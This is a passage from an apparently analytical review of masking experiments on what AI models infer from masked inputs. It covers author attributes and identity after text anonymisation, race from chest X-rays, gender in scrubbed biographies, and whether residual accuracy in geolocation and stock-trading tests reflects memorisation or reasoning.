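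Shen and colleagues also used the Azure tool, and in their test accuracy on location fell to about 10%. The texts may explain this. Yukhymenko and colleagues had language models play 300 invented people and told them to write comments that strongly reflected their backgrounds without stating personal details outright. That leaves fewer place names for an anonymiser to find and more indirect clues for it to miss. GPT-4 also read all of a person's comments together, about 26 on average, so a clue deleted from one comment could survive in another. The comments may also differ from real ones because GPT-4 wrote the people's profiles, so they may rely on clues that GPT-4 associates with a place.

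An anonymiser that rewrites whole passages can alter the deeper layers of cues. In *Stop Tracking Me!* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), one language model guesses the writer's attributes and explains each step. A second model then rewrites the passages the first relied on, paying extra attention to words that a small model weighted heavily, and the process repeats. The table shows how well Llama 2 13B, an older open model, inferred eight attributes before and after anonymisation.

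| Attribute | Original | Rewritten | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 73.61% | 6.94% | 0.09 |
| Place of birth | 83.75% | 15.00% | 0.18 |
| Occupation | 51.06% | 17.02% | 0.33 |
| Relationship status | 57.14% | 28.57% | 0.50 |
| Age | 36.36% | 23.64% | 0.65 |
| Gender | 79.25% | 52.83% | 0.67 |
| Income | 51.25% | 41.25% | 0.80 |
| Education | 16.00% | 14.67% | 0.92 |

Guessing explains most of the apparent difference between how easily location and gender can be hidden. If the two genders are equally common, random guessing scores 50%. The corrected retention for gender is then (52.83 − 50) ÷ (79.25 − 50), or 0.10, about the same as for location. The percentages for gender fit a set of 53 texts, which would mean the model got 28 right after the rewriting, one or two more than expected from guessing. Education shows a floor effect because the model could hardly infer it even before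 the rewriting. Income also has few possible answers, and we can't tell how much of the 41% is inference without knowing how common each answer is.

Yan and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently, arguing that anonymisation can't fully protect attributes with few possible values because the attacker still gets a usable guess. That is true for someone worried about being profiled in bulk, but a guess the attacker could have made without reading the text isn't evidence that the text reveals anything. A stronger model could still infer more from the rewritten texts, although its accuracy also started higher and fell further. On the comments from Yukhymenko and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy over all attributes fell from 67.5% to 34.7%, and Llama 2 13B's from 44.6% to 28.1%.

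### Everyone else in the document

A post mostly reveals its author, but many texts are about several people. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, counted what a model could still infer about every person in a document. Part of their material was 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which mention about four people each. Annotators listed the personal facts that a reader could infer from the original, in 15 categories such as age, sex, nationality and occupation. The researchers then anonymised the judgments and had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, infer the facts again. Their main measure adds these up over all the people in a document:

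protection = 1 − (facts still inferred ÷ facts inferable from the original)

One anonymiser was a model trained to find identifying phrases and replace them with labels such as PERSON. It completely hid 99.7% of direct identifiers, such as names, and 92.3% of details that identify someone only in combination. The protection score was 0.33, which means Claude could still infer about two thirds of the facts from the masked text.

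An invented sentence shows why. "The applicant was eight months pregnant when the hospital dismissed her from its nursing staff" contains no name, but it gives her sex, rough age and occupation. A court can't remove these facts without removing what the case is about.

The two-thirds figure somewhat understates Claude's retention, which was roughly three quarters, because its accuracy on the originals was 91% rather than 100%. But the figure also counts all facts equally, including some that are easy to infer. A pronoun is enough to reveal a person's sex, and a guess without one would still be right half the time. A score of 0.33 is less alarming for facts like these than for home addresses.

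How well paraphrasing protected people depended on which model did it. When GPT-4.1 reworded the judgments, the protection score was 0.14, barely above the 0.09 or so that Claude's own mistakes would produce with no editing. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, reached 0.68, the highest score on the judgments, but its versions were the least useful, scoring 0.54 on a combined measure of readability and how much meaning and wording survived. Telling GPT-4.1 to find and remove personal details in listed categories protected people almost as well (0.67) and left more useful texts (0.75). Methods that focus on one person can leave others less protected. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the rewriting, a method that tried to protect the applicant scored 0.47 for the applicant and 0.36 for everyone together.

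### Naming the author

Identifying who wrote a text is much harder than identifying where the writer comes from. There are millions of possible authors, so a random guess is almost never right, and a model can only name people it has read about or whose writing it has seen. Even so, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found that current models can often identify the author from a single text, without web search or a list of candidates.

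The researchers' largest test used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews written by 3,342 people for ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. One of the researchers had helped run the conference and had access to the reviewers' names, which were never public. Claude Fable 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, named the right reviewer for 55.4% of the reviews. The figure was 48.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, 37.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 22.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. On Reddit, Fable named the account behind 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the previous year, but only 2% of comments by people with none.

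Reviewers can reveal their identity by telling authors to cite the reviewers' own papers, which is equivalent to stating a fact. Desai and colleagues measured the effect of this cue using 1,559 recent reviews from journals that publish their reviews. Fable identified the reviewer in 80% of the 106 reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, and in 17% of the rest.

This compares different reviews rather than the same reviews with their citations removed, so it has the same weakness as comparing photographs with and without text. One of the differences can be corrected for. A commercial detector labelled 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-generated, and the models could name the supposed author of only 1 to 4% of those. Of the 770, 749 are in the group without self-citations, and they lower its average. Leaving them out raises Argon's accuracy on that group from 12.5% to 24.6%. Its accuracy on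 reviews with self-citations is 76.4%, so the gap is smaller but still large.

The split also limits how much masking the citations could lower Fable's accuracy. Fable got about 85 of the 106 self-citing reviews right and about 247 of the others, so about three quarters of its correct answers didn't depend on this cue. Even if Fable failed on all 85 after the self-citations were deleted, its accuracy over the whole set would drop only from about 21% to about 16%.

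### How much the topic explains

Because research topics are narrow, a model that knows who works on a problem could name a paper's author without recognising anything about the writing. Desai and colleagues measured how well the topic alone identifies an author. They took 34 recent papers on language technology, all posted after Opus 5.5's training data ended and labelled as human-written by the detector. They gave Opus either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem, one senior and one early in their career. They told Opus that the question was not about who wrote the paper. An answer counted as correct if either researcher was an author of the paper.

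| Opus 5.5 received | Papers with an author named | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Five keywords | 12% | 4 |
| Title and abstract | 53% | 18 |
| Full text | 76% | 26 |

Desai and colleagues conclude that naming a paper's authors requires the full text, not just the topic. That is a fair conclusion from the keyword results. But the title and abstract were enough for 18 papers, compared with 26 for the full text, so about two thirds of the successes may require only knowledge of the field.

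With only 34 papers, the difference of eight is also uncertain. If the full text added eight correct answers and lost none, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is 0.8% under the exact version of McNemar's test. If it added twelve and lost four, the probability is about 8%. The topic prompts also allowed two names, which gave them an advantage over the usual prompt, which asks for a single author.

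An abstract also reflects more than its topic. It carries its authors' style, and the method it describes may continue a group's earlier work. Five keywords isolate the topic better but leave out most of what a colleague would mean by it. Rewriting the abstract in neutral language would come closer to separating topic from style. The full text also adds citations, datasets and details of the method, so the eight extra papers can't all be attributed to writing style.

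### Hiding the style and keeping the content

Desai and colleagues had Argon paraphrase texts to make the author's style less recognisable while keeping the content, then asked the models again who had written them. On papers, Opus's accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%, a retention of 0.90. On stories, Argon's fell from 18.6% to 15.8%. Opus's accuracy fell more on Reddit comments, from 16.8% to 10.4%. Accuracy fell most on a set of 398 private reviews, from about 41% to about 15% for both models.

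Like the topic test, these results show that most of the evidence in papers is in their content. In the private reviews, style or small details seem to matter more than content. But only six people contributed those reviews, so the result may reflect the habits of one or two of them.

Paraphrasing also replaces the author's style with a language model's, and a model that takes a text for machine-written may be less willing to name a person. That would be a masking artifact. To test for it, Argon could rewrite the text just as heavily while keeping the author's style, but this control is missing. The effect can't be large everywhere, since Opus still named authors for nearly a third of the paraphrased papers. The rewriting may also drop an occasional detail or turn of phrase that counted as content, as happens with dialect.

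### Dates as a sign of a human writer

Desai and colleagues also hid a single cue to test a coarser inference about identity, whether a human or an AI wrote the text. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus argued that the text must predate language models because it contained a particular date. This argument is risky because an AI can write about 2015. On texts where a person had the ideas and an AI wrote the prose, Opus judged the prose correctly 80.3% of the time overall, but only 35.4% when it used this argument.

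To test whether the dates were misleading Opus, the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents that contained dates. They asked who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. On each question, Opus changed at most four of its 190 verdicts, no more than when they ran the same prompt again. The same was true of GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon. Opus seems to have added the dates to its explanations after reaching a verdict, perhaps when a text was hard to judge, which would also explain the low accuracy. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker open model, did depend on the dates. After the change, it switched 29 of its verdicts about the ideas from human to AI, and only one from AI to human.

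## Inferences that survive masking: race in medical images and gender in biographies

Sometimes a model keeps giving the right answer whatever the experimenter hides. The best-known case is inferring race from medical images. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained image classifiers to predict patients' self-reported race, then searched at length for the cue that made this possible (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, 2022). Some details appear only in the earlier preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021).

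### Race in X-rays and scans

The researchers measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For Black patients, this is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

Models predicted race from chest X-rays with an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99, and between 0.91 and 0.98 when tested on X-rays from a different hospital system. The AUC was 0.96 for chest CT scans, about 0.9 for X-rays of the neck and hand, and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists do no better than chance at this task, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* on removing identifying details from medical images, so researchers had no expert list of cues to start from.

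Gichoya and colleagues tried to predict race using only characteristics that differ on average between racial groups. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, breast density 0.54, and diagnoses at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together gave 0.65. They also dimmed the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, and a model trained on the dimmed images still reached an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96 for Black patients.

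They conclude that none of these factors explains the result. This is convincing for the recorded numbers, but an X-ray shows more about a patient's build than a single body-mass figure does. The conclusion also fits less well with the AUC of only 0.75 they got when they trained a model on a dataset with an equal distribution of diseases. Balancing a dataset often means discarding images, so a smaller training set may explain some of the drop.

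### Filters, blur and missing patches

The next tests applied filters to chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital. A low-pass filter keeps only the coarse patterns in an image, such as the broad shape of the chest, while a high-pass filter keeps only the fine ones, such as edges and grain. A band-pass filter keeps only a band in between, and a notch filter removes such a band.

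| Test | Remaining AUC | New model trained on altered images? |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter | High until the picture was badly degraded | Yes |
| High-pass filter | High even with no anatomy visible | Yes |
| Band-pass filter | 0.75–0.91 | Yes |
| Notch filter | 0.82–0.91 | Yes |
| Shrunk to 160 × 160 pixels | 0.95–0.96 | Yes |
| Shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels | 0.63–0.66 | Yes |
| Random noise added | 0.74–0.80 | No |
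| Blurred | 0.64–0.72 | No |
| Region the model weighted most covered | 0.67 or higher | No |
| Only the lungs visible | 0.68–0.74 | No |
| Everything except the lungs visible | 0.85–0.87 | No |
| One ninth of the picture removed | 0.90–0.91 | Yes |
| Only one ninth kept | 0.60–0.88 | Yes |

The figures for noise, blur and the covered region come from the published article, and the others come from the preprint. On unaltered images, the AUC was about 0.94 for the network type used in most of these tests and about 0.97 for the one used on the shrunken images.

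As with ROAR, the results for newly trained models show what information the altered pictures still contain. They can differ considerably from the original model's results, as they did for blur. New models still worked on low-pass filtered pictures, which are also blurred, until the blur was severe. The original model did poorly on blurred pictures, perhaps because it was not trained on any, although the strength of the blur may also have differed.

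The notch filter and the missing patches are hide-one tests, and the band-pass filter and the single patches are keep-one tests. They show that no single band of detail or part of the picture is necessary, and that many are nearly sufficient. Each of the three patches along the top gave an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88 by itself, while the bottom-centre patch gave only 0.60. But removing a top patch reduced performance about as little as removing the bottom-centre one, because the other eight patches contained enough information.

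X-rays also carry markers, often near a corner. If staff used different markers for different groups of patients, a model could learn race from them. The researchers didn't mask the markers separately, but the AUC was 0.91 with the top-right patch removed. It was 0.82 with only the central patch, a result that a marker in a corner can't explain.

Models trained on high-pass filtered X-rays still predicted race well, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize the images as X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that information about race is extremely hard to isolate, and that attempts to make medical models "colorblind" by removing it are unlikely to succeed.

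### Attempts to explain the result

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, removed the spatial layout of the images. For each of 298,827 X-rays, they calculated the share of pixels with each shade of grey, then trained models on those shares alone. In their main result, the models distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77.

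That figure may be a mistake. They pair it with an accuracy of 68.5%, while their neural network has an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUC of 0.68 on the same data, so they may have swapped the better model's two numbers. On the individual datasets, the best models based on decision trees had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.74. Shades of grey therefore contain some information about race, but far too little to explain an AUC of 0.97. The source of that information is also unclear, because both the patient's build and the machine's settings affect the shades.

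In a more informative test from the same study, Burns and colleagues used whole X-rays from a single make and model of machine. The AUC was 0.99 whether or not they also fixed the voltage and kept the exposure within a narrow range. If the model had been inferring race from differences in voltage or exposure, these controls should have lowered the AUC. Burns and colleagues don't report holding the patient's position constant, though using one type of machine may have partly done so.

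*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lotter for the finding that technical factors in how X-rays are taken, such as the view, are major contributors to race recognition. The view is the direction in which the beam passes through the chest: from the back, the front or the side. If a hospital takes more of one group's X-rays from the front because more of those patients are too ill to stand, the view becomes a clue to race. Masking one patch won't remove this clue, because the view changes the proportions of the whole picture. Gichoya and colleagues had argued that two of their hospitals imaged everyone by the same process, "presumably independently of race". Lotter's finding casts doubt on that assumption, though technical factors may still leave much of the signal unexplained.

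Sutariya and Petersen tested how much a diagnostic model reveals about race by training a network to recognise diseases, freezing it, and training a small race classifier on its internal features. The classifier's AUC was 0.64, compared with 0.80 to 0.86 in a similar test in the 2021 preprint. Sutariya and Petersen left out side views, as Lotter's findings suggested, but they also used one image per patient, balanced the test set by race and disease, and included Hispanic patients, so the difference between the studies can't all be attributed to excluding side views.

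They then tried hiding what lies outside the lungs.

| Pictures | Race AUC, same hospital | Race AUC, new hospital | Diagnosis AUC, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Masked outside the lungs | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping because it lowers race recognition at the new hospital and hardly affects diagnosis. The drop is about a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing. But cropping made no difference at the original hospital, where the race classifier had been trained. The cropped model may contain just as much information about race, in a form that transfers less well to another hospital's images.

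In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further and conclude that models tell racial groups apart through differences in how hospitals take the pictures rather than through anatomy. Their system compares two large sets of X-rays and describes in words how they differ. On 57 pairs of sets with a known difference, its top description was right 47% of the time. Such descriptions can suggest cues to mask, but they can't show that a model uses those cues.

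A classifier may recover information that plays no part in a diagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen cite work by Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much information about race in the features of a network trained on everyday photographs as in those of models trained to diagnose a single disease. The diagnostic models had therefore learned little or nothing extra about race. Gichoya and colleagues, however, point to known racial disparities in diagnosis and say that models appear to use their ability to recognise race, but their experiments didn't test this.

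### Biographies without names and pronouns

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) used about 400,000 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. The researchers trained classifiers to predict the occupation, once from the full text and once after deleting the obvious gender cues, which were the person's first name and eleven words (eight pronouns, "mr", "mrs" and "ms"). They then examined which remaining words the classifier weighted heavily, to find possible proxies for gender.

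The deletions leave clues such as "husband" and "women's college", and later researchers disagree about how much information remains. *What's in a Name?* (2019) tested two bias-reduction methods on the same collection. Both reduced bias even less on the scrubbed biographies than on the originals, and the study suggests that scrubbing had probably already removed most of the information about race and gender. But a small improvement could also mean that the methods missed the information that remained.

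*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) used the scrubbed biographies to study bias in language models. Its measure compares how often a classifier recognises women and men in the same job:

gap = share of women in the job classified correctly − share of men in the job classified correctly

If a classifier recognised 60% of female surgeons and 70% of male ones, the gap would be −10 points. The study describes this pattern, with female surgeons recognised less often than male ones. Some difference in wording must still be affecting the classifier, but it needn't be inferring anyone's gender. If female surgeons wrote more about teaching, for example, a classifier that linked teaching with professors would miss more of them.

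Asking a model for the person's gender would be a more direct test, but it needs the right guessing baseline. *TaCo* (2023) calculates that always guessing the more common gender in a person's occupation is right at least 62% of the time in this collection. A model that scored 62% on scrubbed biographies might have recognised only the occupation. Deleting other words can't push accuracy on gender below 62% as long as the biography still reveals the occupation.

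Current language models can infer gender from indirect cues, as Gemini 3 Flash did in the résumé experiment by Tan and colleagues. Those researchers knew which cues to remove because they had planted them, but nobody has a list of the cues in a real biography. Having a model rewrite the text, as Yan and colleagues did with people's posts, can hide gender without such a list. This method has no obvious equivalent for X-rays, because doctors need the original detail.

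### A signal with no single cue

A model can be accurate even when every cue is weak. Suppose a picture contains 101 independent hints about a yes-or-no question, each of which is right 55% of the time. A model that goes with the majority is right about 84% of the time. Hiding the hints one at a time would show almost no effect, and hiding ten at once lowers accuracy only to about 83%. Even with 90 hidden, the model is right 63% of the time.

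Group masking can't help here because there is no list of cues to group. Hiding enough of the input to stop the inference would also make the input useless for most other purposes.

A model isn't necessarily reasoning just because no cue explains its accuracy. The networks that predicted race from X-rays were ordinary image classifiers, trained on images labelled with each patient's race. They had learned a statistical pattern that people haven't managed to describe. Even decision trees predicted race better than chance from counts of grey pixels.

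The X-ray results might reflect a physical signal spread through the body, such as a slight difference in tissue. The difference needn't be genetic, since race is a social category, and the cancer institute's workshop summary suggests that differences in general health or severity of disease might be involved. The results might also come from a confounder in data collection, such as the view or the software that processes the picture. Finding the signal in every patch doesn't rule out a confounder, because processing software can change the contrast across the whole picture.

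To separate these two explanations, researchers could X-ray the same patients with different machines, views and processing. If the predicted race stays the same for each patient, the signal is probably in the body. If it changes with the set-up, the model is probably responding to how the hospital took the image. An easier test would give the model only the empty background around the patient. Accurate predictions would then point to the machine or the processing, although scattered radiation from the body might contribute a little. Burns and colleagues suggest a study planned in advance, with one machine, one protocol, and controls for body-mass index and disease. If recognition stayed near 0.99 in such a study, differences in procedure would be a poor explanation.

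The third possibility is a specific cue that nobody has thought to mask. It would have to appear in most parts of the picture and survive both kinds of filter, which rules out a label or a single bone but not a pattern left by the detector. Researchers who found such a cue could test it by removing it from every picture and training a new model. An AUC close to 0.5 would show that the cue was the explanation, while a high AUC would mean the pictures also contain other information about race.

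## What residual accuracy says about memorised knowledge and general reasoning

Without any visible text to go on, o3 still named the right city for 24% of the street photographs that Li and colleagues collected from around the world. The photographs came from 396 cities, so guessing can hardly explain this. It is tempting to conclude that the model got the rest by general reasoning. That argument needs four premises:

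1. The hidden cues were the ones that trigger stored knowledge.
2. Nothing left in the input triggers stored knowledge.
3. The model didn't reconstruct the hidden cues.
4. The remaining accuracy is above the guessing baseline.

The four premises rarely hold, and even if they all do, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the model may be relying on a learned statistical pattern, as the X-ray classifiers did.

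### Where the argument fails

Signs trigger stored knowledge and also supply information for reasoning. One of Li and colleagues' photographs shows a freeway near Seattle, where one sign puts the Shoreline exit half a mile ahead and another gives the distances to three later exits. Judging by its explanation, Gemini 2.5 Pro used stored knowledge to recognise these as exits on Interstate 5, then used the distances and the direction of travel to estimate the camera's position. Its estimate was within about 600 metres of the true position. Painting over the signs would remove both the trigger for the knowledge and the information used for reasoning, so any remaining accuracy would not show how much reasoning contributed to the original answer.

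What is left in the picture usually still triggers stored knowledge. In a suburban street in Hildesheim, o3 read no place name but still answered Germany, citing the paving, the mesh fences and the design of the traffic signs, although it chose the wrong city, Potsdam. Li and colleagues point out that even colours can help, because road centre lines are typically yellow in the United States and white in Europe. Recognising a country from such details relies on stored facts, just as understanding a Latvian word does.

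If an experimenter hid every cue that matches a known fact, the photograph would contain no evidence of its location. A model can't infer Austria from a kerb by logic alone. Any correct answer to "Which city is this?" that isn't luck therefore depends on something the model has learned about places, and the useful question is how much the answer also depends on reasoning. Inferring other attributes, such as the age of the writer who turned 30 three years ago, requires almost no such facts.

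A recovery test can check whether a model has reconstructed the masked information, though it may miss a partial recovery. The commercial models succeeded at recognising masked companies, which shows that reconstruction is common enough to worry about.

Accuracy above the guessing baseline is easier to establish, but the baseline must also be chosen carefully. A model that defaults to Seoul when the cues are inconclusive is using the stored fact that a photograph from South Korea is more likely to come from Seoul than from any other city. Subtracting the baseline removes that fact's contribution to accuracy only if the baseline reflects the model's own default answers.

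### A large drop doesn't prove memorisation

Any reasoner does worse with less evidence, so a collapse in accuracy when the experimenter hides a cue does not show that the model was matching that cue to a memorised fact. If the experimenter hides "three years ago" in the post about turning 30, the model can no longer work out that the writer is 33, although its knowledge and arithmetic are unchanged.

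In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained small models that can recall hardly any facts about named people, places or companies, and gave them passages containing the evidence they needed. When they cut the passages short, one such model's score fell from 92.0 to 86.1. The model had few memorised facts for the missing sentences to trigger, so most of that loss must have come from missing evidence. The score of an ordinary model with the same design fell further, from 91.2 to 82.3.

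A large drop in accuracy can even be a sign that a model knows too little. A model needs to know a lot about Korean streets to fall back on other cues when the shop signs are covered. In the text-covering experiment in *AI Knows Where You Are*, the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano lost far more accuracy than o3, but this isn't evidence that it had memorised more of South Korea.

### What each pattern of results leaves open

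We can narrow down the explanations by also checking whether the model could recover the hidden cue and whether it could have trained on the inputs. In this table, "high" means well above the guessing baseline, and "low" means close to it.

| Residual accuracy | Did the model recover the cue? | Could it have trained on these inputs? | Explanations still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Yes | Instance memory; use of the reconstructed cue; other cues, interpreted with domain knowledge, reasoning or a learned pattern |
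| High | Yes | No | Use of the reconstructed cue; other cues, interpreted in any of those ways |
| High | No | Yes | Instance memory; a partial recovery that the test missed; other cues, interpreted in any of those ways |
| High | No | No | A partial recovery that the test missed; other cues, interpreted in any of those ways |
| Low | Yes | Yes or no | The model didn't connect the recovered cue with the question; its recoveries were lucky guesses; the mask caused errors or refusals |
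| Low | No | Yes or no | The answer needed the cue, either to trigger knowledge or as material for reasoning; the mask caused errors or refusals |

The strongest evidence for general reasoning is high accuracy on new inputs when the model can't recover the masked cue. But domain knowledge could still explain this accuracy, because it applies to new inputs too. Separating knowledge from reasoning requires experiments that instead change what the model has seen, been told or learned.

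### Photographs that nobody has published

Unpublished photographs test for instance memory. If a model has never seen a picture, it can't be recalling where that picture was taken.

All ten models named the right city more often for Li and colleagues' private photographs than for the public street scenes. The researchers say the private set has 220 photographs, but their breakdown by scene type adds up to 270.

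| Model | City accuracy, public street scenes | City accuracy, private photographs | Median error, public | Median error, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 42.0% | 60.8% | 8.2 km | 0.9 km |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.1% | 58.7% | 4.2 km | 0.7 km |

So the models don't need to have seen a photograph to locate it. But the comparison can't rule out that instance memory contributed to the public scores, because the private photographs were probably easier. The public scenes cover 123 countries, while several of the published examples from the private set come from American towns such as Duluth and Lubbock. The models got the country right in about 97% of cases. If easier pictures raised accuracy by 25 points and the loss of instance memory lowered it by 10, accuracy would still rise by 15 points. It would help to match the two sets for difficulty, for example by asking experienced GeoGuessr players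 to locate the photographs in both.

Unpublished photographs rule out recall of the picture itself, but a model may still recall the view from other pictures. If someone photographs the stepped gable in Riga tomorrow, existing models won't have trained on that photograph, but they may have trained on hundreds of others of the same gable. Unpublished photographs of ordinary streets, away from tourist sights, are a stricter test.

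The researchers report the text-masking test only for the two public sets. Residual accuracy would be easier to interpret if they had also masked the text in the private photographs. Suppose a model without text kept 50% of its accuracy on public photographs but only 30% on equally difficult private ones. The difference would suggest that the model had relied on instance memory for some of its correct answers on the public set.

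*AI Knows Where You Are* describes a more closely matched comparison. The researchers took 270 photographs in Seoul, following their benchmark's plan for types of place, and compared them with their 270 existing Street View images of the city. The table gives accuracy on the Street View images, then on the new photographs.

| Model | Within 100 m | Within 1 km | Within 20 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.3% → 11.1% | 28.5% → 23.7% | 77.8% → 89.6% |
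| o3 | 5.2% → 4.8% | 23.3% → 28.1% | 77.8% → 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.3% → 7.4% | 20.7% → 20.4% | 82.6% → 98.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.0% → 3.3% | 13.0% → 8.1% | 94.1% → 96.3% |

The researchers single out Gemini's fall in accuracy at 1 km, which they say may reflect earlier exposure to Street View or greater familiarity with it. The results give this explanation little support, though it is reasonable because Google makes both Gemini and Street View. Gemini lost 13 photographs, but so did GPT-4o mini, which isn't a Google model, and o3 gained 13. With two different sets of 270 photographs, the margin of error on Gemini's difference is more than seven points either way, so a five-point fall could easily be chance. A model that had memorised particular Street View images should also have lost the most accuracy at the finest distance, but Gemini did slightly better on the new photographs at 100 metres.

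The researchers point out that the new photographs also had better image quality and clearer text, and people taking photographs tend to choose a subject. These differences could hide a real loss of instance memory. A cleaner experiment would retake each Street View image from the same spot, facing the same way, and reduce the new picture to the same sharpness. The 20 km column is a weak test because every picture came from Seoul, so a small model that names Seoul by default gets nearly all of them right.

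A post by an invented person is the text equivalent of an unpublished photograph. Yukhymenko and colleagues generated comments of this kind, which human judges could barely tell from real ones. A model can't recall facts about someone who never existed, so it must infer the attributes from the comments. It may still rely heavily on domain knowledge, since the invented people live in real cities and do real jobs.

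### Hiding company names from a trading model

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, varied the amount of other evidence as well as the mask. They had language models trade shares in the CSI300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, using historical prices in a simulator. To control for what the models remembered, they hid the companies' ticker codes, the dates, both or neither, and checked that the models' tools didn't reveal the real codes.

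They also varied what else the model received. In one condition, it saw only the list of companies and the state of its account. In another, it was given figures calculated from past prices and trading volumes. In the third, it could look up such figures itself with six tools. No condition included news or companies' financial statements. The table shows the median return of Step-3.5-Flash, made by the Chinese company StepFun and the only model tested in all the masking conditions.

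| Other information | Companies and dates visible | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.16% | 0.00% |
| Table of market figures | −3.61% | −3.76% |
| Tools for looking up figures | −2.11% | −1.83% |

When the model saw only company names, it traded on what it remembered about the companies and lost a little money. Once the names were masked, it had no reason to prefer one company to another, so it stopped trading and kept its cash. Masking improved the return slightly, but only because holding cash happened to beat trading. An experimenter who looked only at returns would have missed the more important effect, which was that the model stopped trading.

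With market figures available, hiding the names and dates changed the return by less than 0.3 points in either condition. The model still seems to have used its memory of the companies, because its stated reasons changed completely. When it could see the names, it described Kweichow Moutai as a leading liquor company and Yangtze Power as a defensive utility, although the figures didn't describe either business. With the names and dates hidden, it justified its trades by ranking the anonymous shares on recent returns and volatility. The model still mentioned brands and industries when only the dates were hidden, but mostly stopped when only the tickers were hidden, so the tickers seem to have triggered most of the stored knowledge.

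These reasons come from a handful of published examples, and they may not be why the model chose the trades. If they are representative, the model reached nearly the same score by two different methods, so high retention doesn't mean that it works the same way with and without the names.

Zhu and colleagues also ran a recovery test. They showed ten models 200 masked cases and asked which company and date each one came from. The best attacker's first guess was the right company in at most 3.0% of cases, and its top five guesses included the right company in 10.2%. The researchers consider this close to chance, but five random guesses among 300 companies would include the right one only 1.7% of the time. The mask may therefore leak a little, though far less than the company news did.

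In the benchmark's main results, ten models traded shares from January 2024 to April 2026 with companies and dates hidden. Five beat the 36.9% return from holding the index, and the best, Qwen3.6-Plus, made 85.3%. Because the mask had largely removed memory as an explanation, beating the index looks like evidence of skill in choosing shares, but that conclusion depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

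To check, Zhu and colleagues divided each day's return into three parts:

portfolio return = common movement of the shares + return from style + return from selection

"Style" means a general preference, such as for shares that have recently risen or whose prices swing widely. Selection is the return that remains after accounting for the common movement and style, and it comes closest to measuring skill at picking companies. For Qwen3.6-Plus, the common movement and style contributed 71 points, and selection contributed −0.7. Selection returns were negative for every one of the ten models except Claude Opus 4.7, at +0.2.

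So a model could beat the market with every name hidden by favouring rising shares in a period when that strategy did well. The preference may itself come from stored knowledge, because finance textbooks discuss buying shares that have recently risen, and that advice applies whether or not the company is named. The model could still use such general knowledge about investing when hidden names kept it from using what it knew about particular companies.

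### Supplying the missing fact

If the experimenter suspects that a model lacks a fact, they can put the fact in the prompt. Crossing this with masking gives four conditions. Take photographs of roads with roadside bollards, and a fact sheet that says which countries use which kind. In an invented experiment, the share of photographs for which the model names the right country might be:

| | Bollards visible | Bollards hidden |
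|---|---|---|
| No fact sheet | 40% | 30% |
| Fact sheet on bollards | 60% | 31% |

The sheet adds 20 points when the model can see the bollards and one point when they are hidden. The model could therefore see the bollards and apply a rule to them, but it lacked the knowledge the sheet supplied. The one-point gain shows that the sheet didn't give away the answers in some other way, such as by listing only the countries in the test.

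If the sheet had added nothing even with the bollards visible, the likely explanation would be either that the model had already memorised the facts or that it couldn't apply them, perhaps because the bollards were too small to make out. Asking it in words which countries use a black-capped bollard would help to show which explanation is right.

An experimenter can apply the same design to residual accuracy. After hiding the text in a set of street scenes, they could give the model a sheet of facts about the kerbs, plants and road markings that remain. A jump in accuracy would mean that the model had lacked knowledge it needed, and that it could reason with the facts once it had them. A control sheet of the same length on an irrelevant topic would show whether extra text changes the answers by itself.

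Invented facts make the test stricter. If researchers tell the model that a fictional country paints its kerbs in green and white stripes, and the model assigns an edited photograph with such kerbs to that country, it can't have used a stored fact about kerbs. The test would measure its ability to apply a rule to a picture, which is closer to general reasoning than anything masking can isolate.

One study used part of this design by giving GPT-4 news coverage of seven Swiss court rulings. It didn't also vary what the rulings revealed, so its result can't show how the news and the remaining details combined to affect the model's answers.

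### Training a model without names

A more drastic approach is to train a model that never acquires the knowledge. Cohen and colleagues used software to find names in the training text, such as those of people, places, organisations and products, and replaced them with placeholders such as "PERSON74". They left dates and numbers unchanged. Each name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document, so the model can follow who did what but can't learn where a real person was born.

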